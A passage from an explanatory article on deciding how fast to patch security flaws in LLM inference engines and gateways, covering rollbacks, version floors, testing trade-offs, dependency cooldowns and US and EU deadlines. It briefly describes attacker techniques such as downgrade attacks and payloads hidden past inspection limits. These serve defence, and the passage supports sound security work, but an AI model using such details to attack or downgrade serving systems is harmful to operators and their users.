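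An operator can also return to the vulnerable version with a workaround in place. This would have suited the Mooncake flaw, which affects only servers that use the integration. NVD's *CVE-2025-32444 Detail* lists 0.8.5 as the first fixed version, so an operator who had trouble with 0.8.5 could have returned to the previous version with Mooncake off, giving up that way of moving caches between machines. The workaround has to be in place before the first old replica receives traffic, and by then the operator should have replayed the attack in staging against the old version with the workaround applied.

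A **backport** applies only the security change to the old version. It is most useful when the fix is small but was released with many other changes, any of which may have caused the regression. Miggo traces the Mooncake flaw to two functions in one file, so a backport might have been fairly simple.

Many backports are harder. GitLab's *Patch Releases* explains that as versions of GitLab diverge, a fix may no longer fit the surrounding code. Engineers then have to adapt it by hand for each version and may introduce errors. Each backport also produces a new build that nobody has run in production, so it needs a test that the vulnerability is fixed as well as the usual regression tests.

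The project may not provide a backport. Under the policy in *Releasing security patches*, Apache Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling data-processing jobs, stopped releasing patches for 3.0 when 3.1.0 came out on 25 September 2025. Anyone who wanted security fixes had to upgrade. Under a policy like this, operators who stay on an old version depend on a distributor or their own engineers for fixes. For vLLM, the advance notice that Sidhpurwala announced gives distributors time to prepare a fix for the versions they support.

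A **forward fix** repairs the faulty release with a newer one. The security patch stays in place, but the regression remains until the repair is ready. AWS suggests waiting for a new release when the problem seems specific to one environment. It also recommends tools that compare the source code and library versions of the faulty release with those of the previous one. If an updated library caused the regression, the operator may be able to restore the old library and keep the security change.

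### Version floors

An automated pipeline may roll back a patch before anyone has considered the alternatives. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes pipelines in which a failed check automatically reverses a deployment. This works well for ordinary releases, but with a security patch, a brief slowdown at night could trigger a rollback that returns every replica to the vulnerable version. The service would look healthy the next morning, and people might not realise that it was vulnerable again.

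A version floor prevents this by blocking deployment of any version older than a stated minimum. The rule should also cover the automatic scaling system, which can start replicas from an old image.

A deny list, which names individual forbidden versions, is easier to get wrong. vLLM's image flaw affects every version from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. If an operator forbade only 0.14.0, automation could fall back to 0.13.0, which has the same flaw. Joyner and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such gaps to move a system back step by step to a vulnerable version. Operators still need a deny list to block a bad version that is newer than the good ones. A floor would not have kept out LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious release of October 2026.

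Ordinary version numbers can also make a poor floor, because a backport often keeps the old number. A floor of 0.14.1 would reject a repaired build of 0.13.0. Joyner and colleagues solve this with a separate security version number, which increases only when a release contains a critical security fix. If *s*(*r*) is the security number of release *r* and *m* is the current floor, the system may install *r* only if

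*s*(*r*) ≥ *m*

Each release also states the minimum it wants to enforce. When it starts, it raises *m* to that minimum if *m* is lower. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Release | Security number | Floor once it has started | Rollback allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, vulnerable | 7 | 7 | – |
| B, with the patch | 8 | 7 | To A |
| C, after B has proved stable | 8 | 8 | To B, but not to A |

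The floor rises one release late because security patches can have bugs too. If B had raised the floor to 8 immediately and then failed, the operator could not have gone back to A, even with a workaround that fully blocked the vulnerability. But until C is running, automation can still roll back to A and reintroduce the vulnerability.

Joyner and colleagues designed this scheme for software that updates itself, such as firmware. An inference engine is easier to control because a separate system deploys it, and that system can apply different rules to people and automation. An operator could raise the floor for automatic rollbacks as soon as the patch is in service, but let two engineers approve an exception once a workaround is ready. The exception should expire on its own. Otherwise, an automatic rollback could use it weeks later, when the workaround may be gone.

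Operators must also be able to lower the floor. Some hardware records it in fuses that nobody can reset, which Joyner and colleagues consider a significant risk to reliability. They also describe an attacker who briefly controls the release process and sets the floor to its maximum, so that no ordinary release qualifies. Permission to raise the floor therefore needs as much protection as permission to publish a release.

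### Comparing the hourly losses

An operator can compare what each version is likely to cost per hour. Let *p* be the chance of a breach during one hour on the old version, *L* the loss from a breach and *c* the hourly cost of the regression on the patched version. If a workaround removes a share *e* of the breach risk and costs *w* per hour, going back is cheaper when

(1 − *e*) × *p* × *L* + *w* < *c*

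Suppose that *p* is 2%, a breach would cost $5 million and the regression costs $20,000 an hour. These figures are invented.

| Choice | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|
| Keep the patch | $20,000 |
| Go back without a workaround | $100,000 |
| Go back behind a workaround that removes 95% of the risk | $5,000, plus the cost of the workaround |

The operator should keep the patch if there is no workaround. Rolling back is better if there is one and it costs less than $15,000 an hour, but even a free workaround would have to remove more than 80% of the risk to make the rollback worthwhile.

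The rollback also costs money. If it costs $30,000 in engineers' time and lost capacity but saves $15,000 an hour, it pays off only if the forward fix is more than two hours away.

The operator can usually estimate the cost of the regression from failed requests, refunds and extra GPU time. The expected loss of $100,000 an hour is much less certain. It assumes a 2% chance per hour, or 38% per day, which might be realistic for an unprotected gateway just after a detailed advisory but is far too high for most servers. If the chance is 1% per day, the expected loss falls to about $2,100 an hour, and rolling back is the better choice even without a workaround. The two choices have the same expected cost at 0.4% per hour, or about 9% per day.

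Public forecasts don't settle the matter. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw anywhere in the next 30 days. For the Mooncake flaw, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-32444* gives 2.5% and Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32444* gives 1.0%. The figures may differ because EPSS scores change over time and the two sites recorded them on different dates.

If an operator treated these as the chance of a breach on its own server and spread them evenly over 30 days, the expected losses would be about $170 and $70 an hour, both hundreds of times lower than $100,000. But EPSS doesn't account for an individual operator's settings, and an exposed server could face a much higher risk than forecast. The $5 million is also a guess, and any error in it changes the expected losses proportionally.

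Checking whether outsiders can reach the flaw will therefore usually improve the decision more than refining the calculation. If the plausible range for *p* still includes the break-even point, the operator is better off with a response that keeps the vulnerability closed, such as a backport or turning off the faulty feature.

### Keeping versions side by side

A rollback is fastest if the old version is still running. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design at Cisco for guardrails, the filters that check prompts and answers for attacks. Engineers never alter a deployed guardrail. They install each new version beside the old one, and a central program decides which version handles each customer's requests.

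A new detection model first runs in shadow mode, in which it processes requests but its verdicts have no effect. The team checks whether it flags more harmless prompts than the old version, then gradually moves customers to the new model. The process takes days to weeks. If something goes wrong, the team only has to send requests back to the old version, which is still in place.

Swanda and colleagues report that use in companies has validated the platform, but they give no figures for how quickly or reliably it rolls back. They built it for detection components, not inference engines. A second copy of a 405-billion-parameter model would occupy another 16 GPUs. An outdated engine may also let an attacker read everything in its memory, which is worse than an outdated guardrail missing an attack. The design would suit a gateway better because a gateway holds no weights, but the operator would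 have to block all access to the old copy while it is on standby.

### How much worse a new version must be

An automatic rollback needs a margin, the amount by which the new version may perform worse than the old one before the system withdraws it. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, treat this margin as something to test instead of "fixed operational folklore". They studied prediction models that need retraining as the data change. Each retrained model handled 20% of cases at first and then all of them. If its accuracy fell below the old model's by more than the margin, the system restored the old model.

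The tests used 13 streams of tabular data, such as weather and airline records. Eight were real, and five had artificial changes added. Lowering the margin from 3 percentage points to 1 improved the average result on two streams of insect-sensor data but made no clear difference on four others. Raising it from 3 points to 5 made no clear difference in either group.

Removing the canary and rollback improved results on 11 of the 13 streams when the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction. The canary had rejected many new models that would have done better than the old ones. When the retraining penalty was higher, the full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, though only within certain penalty ranges. The best settings also varied from stream to stream, so an operator can't assume that another operator's margin will work.

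None of these tests involved serving software, and none of their unnecessary rollbacks reopened a security hole. Still, an operator can check its own rollback margin in a similar way. Suppose the old and new versions both fail on 1.0% of requests, and each handles 3,400 requests during a canary. If the system rolls back whenever the new version's measured failure rate is more than 0.1 percentage points higher, it will withdraw a patch that does not raise the failure rate about 34% of the time.

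With a margin of 0.5 points, a false alarm happens only about 2% of the time, and the system still catches about 85% of faults that raise the failure rate to 1.8%. Sadeghian and colleagues note that checking repeatedly during a canary makes false rollbacks more likely. The wider margin is usually better for a security patch, because a false alarm either restores the vulnerable version or, if a version floor blocks the rollback, alerts an engineer unnecessarily.

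## How much testing an urgent patch should wait for

Longer testing before a release would prevent some rollbacks, but the vulnerable version keeps running while operators test. The three main views on an urgent patch are to install it at once, to test it first, or to block the attack with a workaround while testing the patch.

### The three arguments

The argument for patching at once has four premises:

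1. Attackers can start within hours of an advisory, sooner than a thorough test can finish.
2. A patch that breaks the service soon shows it.
3. The operator can then roll back, so the disruption is short.
4. An outage ends, but stolen prompts stay stolen.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Even if a hurried patch is more likely to do harm than an attacker is, an operator may prefer to risk the patch because its harm can be reversed. The second and third premises are weaker for model-serving software, because Anthropic's 2025 faults lasted days or weeks without registering as server errors, and rolling back a security patch reopens the vulnerability.

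People who would test first argue that security patches break things often enough to matter, that faults in serving software often produce fluent wrong answers that nobody notices, and that staging catches a useful share of these faults. They also assume that an attack during the test is unlikely. They can also argue that some of the harm from a faulty patch is irreversible. A wrong total may be in a customer's accounts before engineers find the bug, and a change OpenAI made to its servers in March 2023 caused ChatGPT users' data to leak more often.

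The argument for shielding first is that a workaround can give operators most of what both other sides want. The argument depends on there being a workaround for the known attack that is quicker and safer to apply than the patch and keeps blocking the attack until the tests are finished. For large models, a workaround is quicker because a firewall rule can protect every replica within minutes, without reloading any weights. The argument also depends on the operator installing the patch afterwards, because only a patch or an upgrade can remove a flaw completely without removing functionality, according to the *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* from NIST, the US standards institute.

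A simple inequality shows where the three views part. Let *r* be the chance that the patch has a fault that matters to this service, *g* the share of such faults that another hour of testing would catch, and *D* the damage if one reaches users. As in the rollback calculation, *p* is the hourly chance of a breach on the old version, *L* is the loss from a breach, and *e* is the share of the risk that a workaround removes. Another hour of testing is worthwhile if

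*r* × *g* × *D* > (1 − *e*) × *p* × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a faulty patch (*r*) is 5%, the damage from releasing one (*D*) is $200,000 and the loss from a breach (*L*) is $5 million. The first hour of testing might catch half of the faults, because a patch that stops the engine from loading its model fails immediately. That hour is worth $5,000. If the second hour catches another 15%, it is worth $1,500. With a breach risk of 0.05% per hour, waiting costs $2,500 an hour, so the operator should test for one hour and then release. A workaround that removes 90% of the risk cuts the cost of waiting to $250 an hour, and testing is then worthwhile until an hour catches less than 2.5% of the faults. With a breach risk of 2% per hour and no workaround, waiting costs $100,000 an hour, which is far more than even the first hour of testing is worth.

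So the disagreement is mostly about facts: how often patches are faulty, which faults staging tests catch, how well workarounds block attacks, and how easily attackers can reach the service.

### How often a security patch breaks something

The best recent figures on how often fixes need further fixes come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. A kernel fix normally includes a reference to the earlier change it repairs, and Beale (2026) used these references to count follow-up fixes in *Security Fix Dynamics*. For every 100 fixes with CVE numbers, there were 6.0 follow-up fixes within 180 days and 8.9 within two years.

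A follow-up may mean that the original fix broke something, or only that it was incomplete. Beale cites earlier work by Li and Paxson that separates the two cases, based on more than 4,000 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. Beale also cites a study by Yin and colleagues of fixes to large operating systems.

| Study | What went wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | A security fix caused a new problem | About 5% of fixes |
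| Li and Paxson | A security fix was incomplete | About 7% of fixes |
| Yin and colleagues | A fix for a bug in a released operating system was incorrect | About 15–24% of fixes sampled |
| Beale | A kernel security fix needed a later fix within two years | 8.9 later fixes per 100 |

None of these figures covers inference engines, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for one. Liu and colleagues counted bugs in five engines, but didn't measure what share of patches introduced one. An operator can look at its own upgrade history, though a small company won't learn much from it. Even if 20 upgrades in a row went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

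The rates are also for single fixes, but an operator usually installs a whole release. Ordinary kernel changes receive 7.6 follow-ups per 100 within 180 days. If an engine's changes were equally reliable, a release with 200 of them would need about 15 follow-ups. Many would concern features that a given operator doesn't use, but there is still a strong reason to backport the security fix alone when practical.

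The size of the fix also matters. Kernel fixes of one or two lines had 2.3 follow-ups per 100 fixes within two years, compared with 22.6 for fixes of 41 to 80 lines. The median security fix changes only seven lines. However, fixes are somewhat riskier than ordinary changes of similar size, with 1.1 to 1.5 times as many follow-ups in each size class up to 320 lines. An operator can reasonably test a two-line length check less than a rewritten decoder, provided the release contains little else.

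These rates may be changing. Beale found that kernel developers fixed old code about three times as often in the third quarter of 2026 as in the year to September 2025, probably because AI tools find more bugs. Between the summer half of 2025 and that of 2026, the share of fixes to code more than six months old that had a recorded tester fell from 11.8% to 6.9%. If the same is happening in inference engines, operators can rely less on the maintainers' testing. But follow-ups to new security fixes within 90 days also fell, from 4.4 per 100 fixes to 2.5. Beale can't yet tell whether the fixes are better or developers are too busy with old code to notice the faults.

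AI-written repairs have been studied mainly in settings other than model-serving APIs. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) examined language models that repeatedly repaired infrastructure code, the files that describe how to set up servers and networks. Security got worse at some point in 13.8% of 5,968 repair sequences, or in 3.3% under a stricter definition of a regression.

### What more testing would have caught

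Beale's data also show how slowly some faults surface. For kernel fixes of all kinds made between 2018 and 2023, the running total of follow-ups per 100 fixes was 2.4 after 30 days, 4.1 after 90 days, 5.2 after 180 days, 6.4 after a year and 7.6 after two years. About a third of the two-year total came in the first month. After 90 days, each doubling of the time since the fix added only about 1.2 follow-ups per 100 fixes.

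This supports a short wait over a long one, because developers find the most faults per day early on, and even a very patient operator would miss many. The figures cover faults that kernel developers found and fixed, not those a staging test finds, so they don't show whether a given operator should test for an hour or a day. But they are evidence against routinely holding back every security patch for a month to let others find the bugs.

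Evidence from the Firefox browser suggests that ordinary testing misses many security flaws. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) examined 72 bug reports from Mozilla, Firefox's maker, where the fix had introduced a security problem. Developers had discussed security in only 6% of the reports, and users found most of the resulting vulnerabilities. The sample excludes bad fixes that Mozilla's tests stopped, so we can't tell from it how many there were.

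Patches from trusted developers also need testing. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) studied patches that Mozilla moved straight into a more stable version of Firefox because they seemed urgent. The patches that caused faults were more likely to come from experienced developers. Two likely reasons are that experienced developers get the hardest problems and that release managers may check their work less closely.

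### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In early December 2025, it was shielding customers from CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular web framework. Cloudflare's web application firewall inspects requests to customers' sites and blocks malicious ones. According to Cloudflare (2025), the firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of a request's body in memory to inspect it. Applications built with Next.js, a React-based framework, accept up to 1 megabyte by default. Presumably an attacker could have hidden the harmful part of a request beyond the first 128 kilobytes, so Cloudflare began raising its limit to 1 megabyte.

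It released this change gradually. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a configuration system that has no gradual rollout and reaches every server within seconds.

The tool relied on a rule whose action was "execute", meaning that it ran another set of rules. The engineers followed Cloudflare's standard procedure for disabling a misbehaving rule with a kill switch, but nobody had ever used the switch on an "execute" rule. The software skipped the rule as intended. Because of a bug that had been in the code for years, it then tried to read the rule's results. Those results didn't exist, so the software failed and returned an error to the visitor.

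The failure affected customers who used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its managed set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served. The change went out at 08:47 UTC, automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and the service had recovered by 09:12. The lost traffic was equivalent to about seven minutes of complete outage (28% of 25 minutes).

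This outage offers support to both sides. The fault was obvious, and undoing the change ended it within half an hour, as people who favor patching at once would expect. Undoing the change was also safe, because it only turned an internal tool back on. But a short test would probably have prevented the outage, since nearly every request to an affected site failed. Trying the kill switch first on one server with the older proxy and the managed rules would have been enough.

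The change that failed in this case was part of a shield, an incidental step that looked harmless, so the case counts most against the view that shielding is safer than patching. An operator who blocks video links at the gateway or turns off a feature in vLLM is also changing a production system. It makes sense to try the workaround on one replica for a few minutes before applying it everywhere, and to use the same gradual release for configuration as for code.

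Cloudflare had reached a similar conclusion before the outage and was already working on gradual rollouts and health checks for configuration data, but had not finished. Its previous large failure, on 18 November, also began with a security-related change that spread to the whole network. That failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to a later post by Cloudflare (2025).

It also planned to make more components "fail open", so that a corrupt configuration file lets traffic through without a security score instead of blocking it. This keeps the service available but can silently disable a protection. If a rule is the only protection for an unpatched inference engine, the operator should probably have it block requests when it fails.

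The failure rate of workarounds is unknown, but vLLM's incomplete check on links and its ignored `trust_remote_code` setting show that such protections can have gaps. A workaround that removes a whole route, such as closing a port, is easier to trust than one that must recognise every malicious input.

### The risk of installing a release on its first day

An operator who installs every release immediately may install malware, as some LiteLLM users did in March and October 2026. One defence is a "dependency cooldown", a rule that a build may use a new version only after it has been public for some days. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) presents William Woodruff's case for this. People usually spot a malicious release quickly, often within hours, so those who upgrade automatically on the first day run the greatest risk.

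Datadog Security Labs found that waiting a week, or even a day, before installing new releases would have stopped the spread of malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package. Most package managers now have a setting for this. Willison (2026) lists the options in pip and uv, two common installers for Python, the language of most serving software.

Operators can exempt security fixes from waiting periods so that urgent patches aren't held up. InfoQ (2026) reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's libraries, now waits at least three days after an ordinary release before proposing the update, but doesn't delay security updates.

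The exemption applies only if someone labels the release as a security fix. A tool would probably have treated Ollama's unannounced memory fix as an ordinary update. Even so, a three-day wait would have mattered little compared with the two months that passed without a notice.

Exempting a whole package from the waiting period, which some package managers allow, is more dangerous. If an operator had exempted LiteLLM to get one urgent fix and forgotten to remove the exemption, the malicious version 1.107.0 would have gone straight into its next build, unless the operator had pinned the version. Exempting only the version that the advisory names is safer.

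According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or sabotage by a maintainer. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting does nothing to identify malicious code, and accepts a short wait only as a fallback. Sonatype sells a tool that inspects new releases, but its objection is fair, because a cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem in time. For an urgent fix, an operator with enough skill can avoid much of the problem by reviewing and backporting only the security change, since seven lines are easier to review than a whole release.

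### What the law requires and what official guidance advises

In the United States, the strictest deadlines apply to federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04*, a binding directive of 10 June 2026, bases the deadline on four questions: whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether untrusted people can reach the system over a public network, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker gets total or only partial control. Disclosure of all the information on the system counts as total control.

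CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations:

| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline if not in the catalogue | Deadline if in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with a forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with a forensic check |
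| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with a forensic check |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

Under the table, taking a server off the public internet extends an agency's deadline for fixing an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control from 3 days to 60, provided the flaw is not in the catalogue. If the flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline is 3 days either way. A workaround that blocks one feature on a public server doesn't extend the deadline, because it doesn't change the answer to any of the four questions.

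Agencies must meet these deadlines by 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls them "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive doesn't cover flaws without a patch. The burden may be smaller than it sounds, though. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that when CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

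Short deadlines are already in use. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal agencies had two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on.

Agencies have at most three days and are supposed to act sooner where they can. An operator who spent all three testing would have been too late for the attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy, which came after half a day. The forensic check can also delay a patch. CISA's accompanying guidance, as Inside Privacy describes it, recommends that agencies collect evidence, including data held only in memory, before they install critical patches. Restarting an inference engine erases that data, so even an operator in a hurry should first copy one suspicious replica's memory. The copy will contain users' prompts and needs the same protection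 as the server.

The directive doesn't bind private companies, though it may affect some of them through contracts. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt new rules on vulnerabilities by the same date, according to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*. A company that sells a hosted model to agencies could therefore face deadlines that its other customers didn't ask for.

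The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is also law, but the part now in force covers reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The Act's technical requirements for products follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

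These duties mean that a manufacturer can't delay the first warning to finish testing, but they don't tell an operator how soon to install a patch. Suppose a company sells office software with llama.cpp inside, and a customer reports that attackers are using a flaw in it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, that report can trigger the deadline for the warning, even if the company no longer supports the product. The company then has 24 hours to send the warning, whether or not it has a patch. Manufacturers have another reason to work quickly, because they don't have to report flaws that they patch before anyone exploits them, according to TechTarget.

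For most private operators, the remaining texts are advice. NIST's 2022 guide describes the conflict between speed and testing but doesn't resolve it. It says that a patch "may be tested before deployment", and warns that testing takes staff time and can still miss problems. It also recommends checking that a patch stays installed, since someone may restore an old version from a backup. In August 2025 NIST added a control for failed updates to its catalogue of security controls, which calls for finding the cause, then drawing up a plan and carrying it out.

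*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies, advises operators to run a full evaluation before they put a new version of a model into service. EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, similarly advises developers to treat a major update like a new model and test its security again. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Both recommendations make sense when the model changes, but a small fix to an image decoder doesn't change the model. If operators read them as requiring a full evaluation before every security patch, known vulnerabilities would stay open longer for little benefit.

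### Four cases

The first case is a flaw that lets strangers run code on a public endpoint, such as vLLM's image flaw on a server with a video model. CISA's table allows at most three days for a fix, and attackers may need less than one to exploit the flaw. The operator should block video input immediately, after a brief trial on one replica. With video blocked, there is time for half an hour of tests to check that the new build loads the production model, that the attack now fails, and that a few hundred standard prompts still get good answers. The rolling release can then begin while longer load tests continue in staging.

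If the product is video analysis, blocking video shuts the product down. The inequality then leaves almost no time for staging, so the operator has to use the first patched replica as the test. The operator can also take the service offline for an hour or two, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2023. Doing so is unpleasant but sensible if the server holds credentials for other systems.

A patch for a timing leak between customers, like the one in vLLM's cache, should wait for much more testing, because an attacker can only use the leak to confirm guesses about someone else's prompt. If CISA judged that attackers could not automate this reliably, an agency would have 60 days to fix it. The cache salt is both a temporary mitigation and a permanent fix, and the operator can turn it on without waiting for a new release if the installed version already supports it.

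The danger here is the change itself, because adding salts makes the existing cache useless at first. This can overload the service, just as restarting many replicas at once can. The operator should run a load test, then add salts for a few customers at a time, starting with any who compete with one another. A few days of testing is reasonable. If a law firm's client names could leak in the meantime, the firm's requests can go to a separate server.

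A crash bug on an internal server and a faulty patch both cause downtime, so the operator can compare them in minutes. Suppose the bug takes the server down for ten minutes once a month, and a hurried patch has a 5% chance of causing a three-hour outage, or nine minutes of expected downtime. Two weeks of testing that halved this risk would prevent 4.5 minutes of expected downtime but allow about five minutes of crashes. The difference is negligible, so the operator may as well include the patch in the next planned upgrade and test it properly. Under CISA's table, the operator would have at least 60 days if nobody is known to exploit the bug.

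A server counts as internal only if outsiders can't influence what it receives. If a public chatbot forwards customers' requests to the server, a customer may be able to crash it repeatedly, and downtime could rise from ten minutes a month to ten minutes an hour. In that case, the operator should block the request pattern that triggers the crash at the chatbot, if possible, and shorten the tests to a day or less.

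A flaw in an unused feature is the easiest case technically, but the official deadline can still be short. CISA's table takes into account whether the system is exposed, but not whether the vulnerable feature is switched on. Read literally, it could give an agency three days to patch the image flaw on a public server that runs only text models. A private operator can leave the patch until the next upgrade if it first confirms that the feature is off by sending a harmless image or trying to connect to the port. If the feature is on but idle, switching it off is a production change that needs its own brief trial. Until the patch is installed, the CI/CD pipeline should reject any configuration that enables the feature.
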